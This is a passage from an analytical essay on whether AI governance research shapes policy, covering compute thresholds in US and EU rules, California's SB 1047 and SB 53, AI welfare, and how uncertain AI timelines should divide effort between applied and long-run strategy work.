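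Dafoe still thought most people should aim for good findings, because that is how they acquire expertise and a reputation. He also wrote that the product model fits better once a problem is in focus, urgent and in need of a written solution, as when a researcher has three weeks to comment on a bill. The 80 per cent figure dates from a time when few such bills existed, so it is probably too high for much of today's applied work.

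### Computing power and the two thresholds

The best-documented case is the compute threshold. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI and defence. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he recommended using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the US president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs.

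Three months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed 10^26 FLOP as one possible threshold above which a regulator could presume that a model might be dangerous. The figure is in an appendix, with the caveat that "we do not have a definite recommendation". The threshold was practical because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. A run of that size would also cost about $100 million or more, so small firms and universities would be exempt. In the same appendix, the paper suggested lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, using a formula tied to how well new models did on standard tests.

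In the same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) urged the White House science office to track the data centres that could train such models and to make them check their customers. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, gave another Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), including security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier system. Six weeks later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the same threshold. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies above the threshold had to notify the government before development, report who held the trained model and how they protected it, and share the results of their red-team tests.

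The closest thing to an inside account comes from an opponent, Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2024 he wrote to Matheny to demand details of RAND's role. He claimed that the order included all six of Alstott's recommendations, and cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety. RAND's spokesperson had described a smaller role, in which RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

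Cruz wrote the letter shortly before an election, and much of it accuses the administration of censorship. He also overstates his claim about the six recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine frontier models before release, much as the aviation regulator reviews rocket launches, and suggested that unsafe models could be held back. The order's reporting rules gave the government no such power. But Cruz was right to raise RAND's interests. Matheny sat on the five-member trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk.

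If Politico's account is accurate, both of Dafoe's models apply. The number 10^26 was a product. Matheny and Alstott had worked at the White House before they joined RAND, so they knew which legal powers an order could use and who would write it. However, it is easy to read too much into such links. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes similar ties between CSET and Biden's officials, but warns that they don't prove the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

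Without this research, Biden would probably still have issued an order on AI, because ChatGPT had already made the subject urgent, but it is less likely that the order would have had the same reporting rule. The exact threshold for reporting mattered less. If a 16-bit calculation counts as 16 bit operations, Matheny's threshold of 10^27 bit operations equals about 6 × 10^25 calculations, a little below the one Biden chose. According to CNAS (2024), no model trained by then had crossed the order's threshold, so either one would have had much the same effect at first.

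Sastry, Heim and colleagues published their long, well-known paper on compute governance in 2024, after Biden's order and after the European Union had agreed on its threshold. The published paper explains the policies but can't have caused either decision, though earlier drafts and conversations may have helped.

The record in Brussels is less clear. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, point out that ChatGPT's popularity surprised the EU's legislators, who had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that was already far advanced. Outsiders offered help while the bill was still being negotiated. In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) explained how to sort general-purpose models into tiers with different duties. In October, Bas's *RCG Position Paper* (2023) gave the negotiators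 paragraphs ready to paste into the law.

In a paper from the same month, Google (2023) argued instead that any extra tier should depend on what a model could do, not on the compute used to train it. It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to settle how to assess risks and which models to cover. The negotiators chose compute anyway, and their agreement of 8 December led to a threshold of 10^25. Google's paper is useful evidence because it describes a realistic alternative. Without a body of research in favour of compute, the negotiators might have accepted something closer to it.

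But none of these papers shows who picked the number. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the agreement, which followed heavy lobbying, to the European Commission, the Spanish presidency, and texts from the Parliament and the member states. A think tank that published a similar idea in September may have persuaded someone, or it may have written down what officials were already discussing.

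The evidence of influence is better for how the Act works in practice. In October 2025 the Commission's research centre published a study of training thresholds by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Lennart Heim, who had worked on compute governance for years, co-wrote it. The European Commission (2025) stated that the series of studies had informed its guidelines on which providers have duties under the Act. The Commission's AI Office, which would use the results, had worked closely with the researchers and helped to shape their questions.

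Even so, the Commission did not act on everything it heard. The study recommended regular reviews of the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

### AI welfare

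In its guide to macrostrategy careers, 80,000 Hours gives AI welfare as an example of long-run research that changed what companies do. AI welfare is the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. 80,000 Hours credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea while they were looking for neglected problems of enormous scale, and says the subject is now "on the agenda at Anthropic".

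The timing is consistent with research having influenced company decisions on AI welfare. Shulman and Bostrom published *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* in 2021, when no company had a programme on the subject. In late 2024 a group led by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, urging companies to prepare for the possibility that some systems would soon deserve moral consideration. Anthropic cited that report when it announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. In August it gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations.

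The ideas reached Anthropic through people as well as papers. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, had joined the company to work on the subject before the report came out. Anthropic had also supported an early project on which the report was based. The company was therefore already interested in the subject when it cited the report, and had helped to bring the research about. This seems better described as field-building than as a case of a finding changing an executive's mind.

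The idea is also older than the guide suggests. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked in 1964 whether robots could be conscious and have civil rights. Chatbots that talk like people would have raised the question again, as they did in 2022 when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that one was sentient. The later research probably changed when and how Anthropic responded. Without it, Anthropic might have left the matter to its public relations staff or taken it up some years later. Other companies could read the same papers, and most have done less in public, which suggests that the views of a company's staff matter more than the strength of the published case.

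This decision is small compared with a statute. It cost Anthropic little and harmed no competitor, so it provides little evidence about whether long-run research can persuade a company to do something expensive.

### Slowing or pacing development

A slowdown would be hard to achieve. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. When senators discussed a pause at Matheny's hearing that April, the witnesses were sceptical. One, who preferred to delay China's access to advanced chips, called it "close to impossible", according to Defense Daily.

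*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published in June 2025, describes how a slowdown might work through what it calls a pause button. A training run above 10^25 FLOP, or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, would lead to closer scrutiny. Tests of what a model can do would help officials adjust the compute limits, but would not trigger a pause directly, because testers may miss unknown risks. The proposal builds on the thresholds in the AI Act and Biden's order, so applied research on one policy contributed to a much more ambitious one.

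By 2026 the idea of slowing or pacing development had appeared in company statements and talks between governments. It is very hard to tell how much of this is due to research. A chief executive who calls for slower progress may have read the literature on pauses, may have seen worrying results in the company's own tests, or may want rivals to slow down. There is no draft or official statement that would let us tell these explanations apart, as there is for the Commission's guidelines. A company can also drop a voluntary commitment more easily than a government can repeal a law.

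Events can influence decisions more than publications do. In May 2026, for example, the White House considered an executive order that would have required the government to test and approve AI models before release. According to the advocacy group Encode, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the process to approving a new drug. At the time, officials were meeting with companies about Anthropic's Mythos and other models that might seriously threaten cybersecurity.

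Alstott had proposed something similar in September 2023, more than two and a half years before the White House seriously considered the idea. It came up when officials were worried about particular models. Research may have helped by providing a workable option. But if nobody had written about pre-release approval, officials could still have borrowed it from the regulation of medicines, as Hassett's comparison suggests.

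The order then failed for reasons that had little to do with research. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that industry figures lobbied President Trump not to sign it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, played key roles. Supporters of the order needed more allies in the Republican Party, where Kahn finds a good deal of support for regulating AI.

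### A veto in California and the law that followed

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and held them liable if they failed. It used the same threshold as Biden's order. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* says the bill's definition combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already paired those two figures. The paper may have influenced the bill, but anyone with public data on chip prices could have estimated the same cost for that much computation.

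The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Large AI companies had lobbied against it. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the biggest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made a similar criticism in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* He believed that people had proposed the compute measure in good faith but that it was already going out of date, because developers were doing more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that regulators could adjust the number, and that some critics of the threshold really wanted no regulation. Newsom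 may have had other reasons for the veto, but he argued for it partly by criticizing the compute threshold, the clause that drew most on compute research.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with academic experts on a better approach. Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and the final version came out in June 2025. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that they report serious incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which does all three and took effect on 1 January 2026.

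Of the cases here, this one has the clearest record of a text before and after a piece of research. In early 2025, SB 53 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the publication and reporting duties in July, a few weeks after the final report, and presented them as a way of carrying out the report's recommendations. He did not get everything, since the final law doesn't require outside audits, although the report had stressed independent checks.

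Wiener had also written SB 1047, and without the report he would presumably have tried again, perhaps with similar duties, since his first bill would have required developers to write safety plans. The report probably had its main effect on the governor, who would have found it hard to reject a bill that followed advice from experts he had chosen. If so, the research mattered because the governor had asked for it, and the same recommendations from a think tank might not have had the same result.

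The veto of SB 1047 also helped lead to SB 53. Without the earlier bill, Newsom would have had less reason to ask for a report. SB 1047 was a failure under the product model, but the people who drafted and debated it learned what the governor and the companies would accept. However, the state went another year without a law, and SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 did.

New York's RAISE Act shows how the effect of one piece of applied research can spread. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The California report deserves part of the credit if New York copied SB 53, and less if Hochul mainly wanted to spare companies two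 sets of rules. Both explanations are plausible, and its writers could not have planned this effect in either case.

### What survived the revoked order

The federal reporting duties ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes in his letter to RAND, that a new president could overturn the order, and they had advised Congress to consider something more permanent. Congress passed no such law before the revocation.

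The reporting rule could have been counted as a success in 2024, but it did not last more than a few months after that. Applied researchers can reduce this risk by recommending a statute rather than an executive order, though an order is quicker and so attracts people with a finished proposal.

Part of the work outlasted the order. In July 2025, six months after the revocation, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described 10^26 as the standard that had emerged for extra scrutiny. SB 53 uses the same number. Officials and researchers also knew more about writing reporting rules than they had in 2022.

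A compute threshold that moves from a federal order to a state law has influenced legislators, but it reduces risk only if the companies above it behave more safely. Governments still can't independently check the compute figures that developers report, so the spread of the 10^26 threshold is better evidence that it influenced policy than that it reduced risk.

### Why lists of successes mislead

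We hear about cases like these because a decision followed the research. Suppose 200 papers each recommend a different rule, and each has a 2 per cent chance of matching a later decision by luck. About four will match. A historian who starts from those four decisions will find an earlier paper recommending each one, even if no official read any of the papers.

A match between the compute threshold and a published proposal is weak evidence of influence. Researchers suggested several numbers and units in 2023, so whichever figure a government chose, someone had likely published one close to it. Alstott's testimony is better evidence, because he had worked in the White House and his colleagues reportedly sent drafts there.

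When research influences a decision, it is usually only part of the cause. Suppose ten decisions each have a 60 per cent chance of happening without research and an 80 per cent chance with it. With the research, eight will happen on average, and the researchers can truthfully claim a part in all eight. But six would have happened anyway, so the research added two.

People who promote long-run research tend to start from its successes. In its guide, 80,000 Hours points readers to achievements that the Future of Humanity Institute picked out in retrospect. It also notes that Toby Ord, a philosopher at the institute, advised the office of the UN Secretary-General after writing *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival. Ord contributed to a UN report that called for AI regulation and new international institutions. 80,000 Hours claims only that the proposals were in keeping with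 many of his ideas, and a call for new institutions falls some way short of a decision to create them.

To its credit, the guide also describes a case where influence did harm. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted an imminent global famine that didn't come. The guide links the book to a US commission on population, to China's one-child policy and to Indian policies that in many states made people undergo sterilisation to get water, electricity or ration cards. These links are open to the same doubts as the favourable ones, because India had already been running a national family-planning programme since 1952. But anyone who credits long-run research with the good decisions that followed it should also assign it some blame for the bad ones.

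Failures are easier to see in applied research than in long-run strategy research. Newspapers report a veto, while a strategy paper that changed nothing drops out of the discussion. Comparing SB 1047 with the rise of AI welfare therefore means comparing a public defeat in applied work with a selected success in long-run work. Long-run research also needs more time, and if an idea takes 15 years to reach a decision, a count made today would understate the influence of most strategy papers written since 2017.

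For these reasons, the cases can't provide a success rate for either kind of work, but they help show which evidence of influence to look for. The strongest is a comparison of successive drafts, as with SB 53. An official statement that a study informed a decision is the next strongest, though officials may cite research to justify a choice they have already made. Participants' accounts rank third, because participants know the most but often have reasons to exaggerate or play down their role. The fact that a paper appeared before a decision is weak evidence, and it is most of what we have for the pacing proposals.

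Funders could get a fairer record by choosing the sample in advance. They could take every AI governance paper that a few organisations published in 2027 and write down which decision each was meant to affect and how likely that decision seemed without the paper. They could then interview the officials involved after two years, which would mostly test the applied papers, and again after ten, which would mostly test the strategic ones. Interviewers should also ask officials which papers they remember without prompting, because almost anyone shown a relevant report will agree that it was helpful.

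## How AI timelines and uncertainty bear on the division

If advanced AI is coming soon, the field should drop some of its long-run questions and concentrate on what governments and companies are deciding this year. A strategy paper that takes ten years to reach a decision-maker is of little use if the decision comes in three. But short timelines also bring certain long-run choices closer, so work on those should continue, although people who expect advanced AI soon sometimes conclude that the field should drop its long-run questions altogether.

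### Probability times leverage

The basic rule for planning under uncertain timelines is to calculate a project's expected value by multiplying the probability of each timeline by the leverage the project would have on it, then adding up the results.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives within four years and a 70 per cent chance that it arrives later. A study of a pending bill would do 10 units of good on the short timeline but only 3 on the long one, because later legislatures would have replaced the law. A study of what an international AI agency should aim for would do 1 unit of good on the short timeline and 8 on the long one. The expected value of the bill study is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, and that of the agency study is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9, so the agency study is the better choice. If the chance of a short timeline rises to 50 per cent, the bill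 study is better, by 6.5 to 4.5. The two are equal at about 36 per cent.

Real forecasts are too spread out to settle a choice that close. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) collects several. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80 per cent range from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Ord, put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. Some of the spread is due to their forecasting different events.

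Someone sure of a short timeline would still have to choose between applied and strategic questions, because many applied projects are slow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it, and a treaty would take much longer. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, expects governance work inside AI companies to matter even on very short timelines, and US government policy to matter on almost all timelines. But he thinks policy in middle powers and in China matters more on medium and long timelines. Someone who expects AI to automate research by 2028 should therefore hesitate before drafting rules for a country that hasn't begun to legislate, even though that work is applied.

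Short timelines also make some strategic questions urgent, such as whether governments should bring AI development under central control. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 post by strategy researchers, lists others, including which checks and balances will stop working once AI plays a large part in society and how serious the risk of a coup will be before AI becomes superintelligent. The post rejects the view that the strategy for the next few years is settled and only implementation remains. If this is right, a short timeline counts against slow projects in both applied policy and strategy, and the field still needs strategists for the next few years.

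### Three scenarios compared

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, tests the common assumption that work has the most leverage on short timelines because few others will have had time to help. Forethought does macrostrategy research, so it has an interest in showing that there is still time for such research.

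MacAskill and Taylor compare three worlds, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably reaches that point first, progress then accelerates sharply, and no binding international agreement is in place. In the 2035 world, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 world, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

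They also separate two ways to do good. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. Preventing a takeover in 2027 is therefore worth less if people would then make poor use of the future.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good a future without AI takeover would be by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that people have avoided the failures in the rows above it. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second.

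| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Empowering people whose values are good enough | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures, such as locking in values too early | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
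| **Product** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(The products for 2045 are recalculated from the factors. The note prints 0.14 for Taylor and 0.043 for MacAskill.)

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 world highest. On short timelines they worry most about a sudden concentration of power, and on long ones about the growing influence of authoritarian governments, above all China's. Taylor estimates that a future saved from takeover in 2035 is worth about 30 per cent more than one saved in 2027, and MacAskill estimates about 55 per cent more. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 world by 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or by just over 1.5 on MacAskill's.

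MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that condition, since few people will be ready if AI comes soon. Funders probably wouldn't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They conclude that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Direct work is best suited to the early part of that range and money to the later part. For efforts to improve the future in other ways, they tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years, because the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher on those timelines and they couldn't tell whether the room for improvement was larger or smaller.

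MacAskill and Taylor described their note as rough, and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the short timeline first. Their own disagreement supports the warning. Taylor's products are at least about four times as large as MacAskill's, mainly because she is far more optimistic about the values of whoever ends up in power, while each author's products differ by less than a factor of two between scenarios. Most of that disagreement cancels when we compare timelines, but it matters a good deal when we compare kinds of work. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, MacAskill's estimates imply that preventing a takeover would by itself secure no more than about 0.07. If he is right, most of what there is to gain depends on questions that many strategy researchers study, such as who should hold power afterwards and how a society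 can avoid fixing its values too soon. On Taylor's estimates, preventing a takeover secures up to four times as much.

### Ord's case for a spread of work

Ord thinks the uncertainty is a reason to spread the work out. Experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 per cent chance that advanced AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after and 24 per cent later still. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability.

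Part of Ord's argument counts against some applied work, because a policy that fits today's companies and leaders may work badly in 2035. His example is American export controls on chips. By 2035, China would have had 13 years to respond by building up its own chip industry. According to Ord, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind. Someone who studies export controls for a bill this year can allow for the problem by asking how the controls would work in a decade, which takes some strategy research.

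Ord also thinks people give up on slow projects too readily. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. Founding a research field takes longer. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for timelines.

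His examples are all projects that worked, and two of them are his own: *The Precipice* and Giving What We Can, a group he founded with MacAskill to encourage donations to charity. These examples show that slow projects can succeed, but not how often they do. He also concedes that work on AI safety and governance may be worth more now than later because so few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

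Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for early AI. He criticizes people already in the field, who he suspects may be betting on short timelines rather than just insuring against them. He isn't sure, because nobody knows what the whole field is doing.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave those timelines a high probability, and he expected work aimed at them to remain fairly useful if AI came late, while work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI came early. Delaney similarly argues that people will have time to change plans if AI turns out to be slow, but not if it turns out to be fast.

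The less likely AI is to come early, the more of its value a short-timeline project has to keep in the late case to be the better choice. Suppose a short-timeline project does 10 units of good if AI comes early and some fraction of that if it comes late, while a long-timeline project does 2 units if AI comes early and 10 if it comes late. With a 50 per cent chance of early AI, the short-timeline project is better if it keeps more than a fifth of its value. With a 30 per cent chance, it has to keep more than about two-thirds.

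Some applied work would pass the stricter test. Knowing how to verify the size of a training run is useful under almost any law, whereas detailed knowledge of one bill loses most of its value if the bill fails. Greenblatt was describing his general impression and gave no cases. Delaney also makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years of continuous effort. MacAskill and Taylor add that outreach to students is much more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. People who postpone such work until they are sure of a long timeline will have lost years that the work needed.

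### How far the answer depends on the multipliers

Trevor Levin (2026) quantified the case for short timelines in *Timelines to what?*, a post for Coefficient Giving's Substack. He argued that people should ask when the most important decisions will come, which may be years before or after AI reaches a particular level of ability. He started from a rough distribution that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation, with 15 per cent of the importance falling before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent after 2036. This is noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for AI itself.

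Levin then adjusted for leverage. He gave work a multiplier of 3 if the decisions come before 2029, 1 if they come between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if they come later. He reasoned that fewer people will be working on the problem if AI comes soon, and that researchers can target their work better when they probably already know the companies, methods and politicians involved.

Multiplying each share by its multiplier gives 15 × 3 = 45, 25 × 1 = 25, 20 × 1 = 20 and 40 × 1/3 ≈ 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each product by that total gives new shares of about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest.

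The multipliers account for most of that 44 per cent. If leverage is the same on every timeline, the share for the period before 2029 returns to 15 per cent and the share for the period after 2036 returns to 40 per cent.

| Multipliers, from earliest period to latest | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin's) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% |
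| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

The bottom row reverses Levin's multipliers (its figures sum to 101 because of rounding). It is an extreme case, but MacAskill and Taylor lean towards later timelines for work on improving the future after a takeover is avoided. The same person could reasonably use the top row for a study of how to contain a misaligned model and something closer to the bottom row for a study of how to share power in an AI-run economy.

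Levin took his multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He wrote that "quite possibly these are totally wrong", though he thought the arguments for a larger ratio were about as good as those for a smaller one. The multipliers may also change if people act on them. Part of the advantage of short-timeline work is that few people do it, and that part shrinks as more people move into it.

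Even if Levin's multipliers are right, the 44 per cent weight applies to a period, and both applied policy and strategy research can affect decisions in that period. He wasn't sure that the field's existing distribution of effort was far from the one his figures implied. His calculation is therefore a reason to prefer projects that can be useful by 2028, though it doesn't show that anyone should leave strategy research. Such projects include a test of how a regulator could check compute reports and a study of which emergency powers a government would need.

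### Leaving speculative questions until later

If AI will soon be good at research, people may be able to avoid some of the choice between applied policy and long-run strategy by leaving the most speculative questions until they know more and have far more help. *Which questions can't we punt?* makes the fullest case for this. It defines an early period that ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times today's level. It offers a guess of about five years for this, with a range of roughly one and a half to fifteen. Research done now that nobody needs until after that point may be worth very little, because AI could then do a hundred times as much of it.

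One proposal is to assume that a question about the later stages of AI can wait unless there is a specific reason to answer it sooner. Researchers would put off questions such as how to design legal systems for superintelligent agents or divide up the resources of space. They would keep studying how AI will change institutions in the next few years, which early choices would be hard to reverse, and how soon AI will be able to help with strategy. They would also continue some work on basic concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is. AI may learn to apply existing concepts before it can devise better ones, so a good concept could stay useful for longer.

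A commenter tested the rule with some arithmetic. If there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise will add nothing, then working on it today is worth about half as much as it would be without that prospect. If the chance is 90 per cent, the work is worth about a tenth as much. Someone whose best late-stage project would otherwise be three times as good as their best early-stage one should therefore choose the late-stage project if the chance is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90 per cent.

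The commenter then considered the field as a whole, assuming that each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same value. On that assumption, a late-stage question should get half as much work as an equally important early one if there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will make the work redundant, and a tenth as much if the chance is 90 per cent. That is more than the minimal first look the post recommended.

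They disagreed about how high the probability could go. The commenter thought it hard to exceed 90 per cent for many questions, because AI might become good at engineering long before philosophy, people outside the AI companies might not get access to the best systems, and a new idea might need years to gain acceptance. One of the post's authors replied by comparing the situation to that of people before the industrial revolution, who could safely have predicted that capacity to think about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the Moon. The author also suggested looking at the cases where help from AI comes too late, and asking how much anyone could do about them today.

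In her April 2026 profile of macrostrategy research for 80,000 Hours, Zershaaneh Qureshi considers a broader version of the proposal, which is that perhaps people should first deal with the AI risks that already seem to be appearing and think later about what a flourishing society would look like. She concludes that some people should look ahead even though many macrostrategy questions are probably not the most urgent ones. Her main reason is that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be the most urgent or when it will be best to act on each one. Today's worries might come to nothing, and a speculative risk might arrive suddenly. She also thinks it unwise to count on automating macrostrategy soon, because AI progress is so uneven across tasks.

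Qureshi's reply is a good answer to anyone who would postpone all long-run research. It has less force against the narrower proposal, which also calls for finding out which questions are urgent, and it doesn't show that anyone needs a plan this decade for dividing up galaxies. The remaining disagreement is about how much work to keep on the late-stage questions. The commenter's arithmetic suggests between a tenth and a half of what those questions would otherwise deserve.

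Another reader pointed out that strategy is almost entirely thinking, so it is unusually easy to hand over to AI. Other preparations have delays that thinking can't remove. Monitoring for new pathogens needs equipment and staff, and a political coalition needs time to form. Researchers who expect a lot of help from AI later should therefore give more weight now to applied work on anything that takes years to build. A different commenter suggested that they also do a little of the late-stage research themselves, because it is easier to automate a job well if you know what good work looks like.

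### Why a field can diversify while its members specialise

Most of these arguments end by recommending a mixture, which is easier for a field than for a person. If each doubling of effort adds the same value, as the commenter assumes, a field should divide its people in proportion to the weight of each timeline. With Levin's figures, 100 researchers would split about 44, 24, 19 and 13 across his four periods, and with equal multipliers, 15, 25, 20 and 40. Either way, every period gets some people, because the first few working on a neglected period add much more than the last few in a crowded one.

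A researcher who divided their week in those proportions would probably be bad at all four jobs. Chip verification and the theory of institutions each take years to learn, and one person's work is too small a share of the field's to noticeably lower the returns on a topic. Once the field is roughly in balance, one more person adds about as much on any of the timelines, so the best choice depends on what that person does well. Delaney draws the same conclusion for people who agree completely about the forecasts. He thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours also contrasted a new graduate with a senior official.

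The field can still end up badly balanced if its members don't know what the others are doing. Suppose 100 researchers all read the same argument for short timelines and each decides, correctly, that one more person working on them would help. If they all move, nobody is left on the longer timelines, and the last 50 to move would have done more good by staying. Ord suspected that something like this might already have happened, while Levin guessed that the balance was about right. Neither had measured it, and headcounts of the field group people by employer or job title rather than by the timeline their work assumes. Delaney suggested studying how much effort now goes to each timeline. A reader of his post proposed a grid of policies against timelines, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, which would also show which policies look good on every timeline.

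### Supporting one policy for different reasons

The members of a mixed portfolio also need to avoid working against each other, and people who disagree about timelines may want different laws. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest cooperating through an *incompletely theorized agreement*, a term from constitutional law for agreeing on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. They recommend this when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Their paper deals with the divide between near-term and long-term concerns, but the same approach can work for people who share a concern and expect AI at different times.

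People concerned with near-term and long-term risks have cooperated successfully on military AI. Someone who fears that today's drones will kill civilians and someone who fears handing weapons to a future superintelligence can both support international limits on autonomous weapons. Stix and Maas point to years of joint work on such limits by activists, lawyers and institutions from both groups, including the Future of Life Institute. The coalition held together because its members could name what they wanted to restrict. According to Green-Lowe, however, the proposal still had no treaty text in 2025, so the coalition has succeeded more at cooperating than at changing policy.

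An agreement between the two groups fails when it rests only on a vague principle. Almost anyone can agree that AI developers should act responsibly, but if a regulator can fund only one programme of tests, that principle doesn't help it choose between testing hiring software for bias and testing large models for help with biological weapons. The two groups would then have to restart the argument they had put aside. Stix and Maas regard such a vague agreement as worse than none, because people stop debating their differences and get no policy in return. They would require any agreement to name a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with specified tests.

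Stix and Maas also argue that a united group has more influence on governments than a divided one. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on specific policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost a chance to shape policy. Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and the fields differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that unity explains the different outcomes. While she wrote the paper, Stix was also coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI, where agreement between factions would have been very useful to her.

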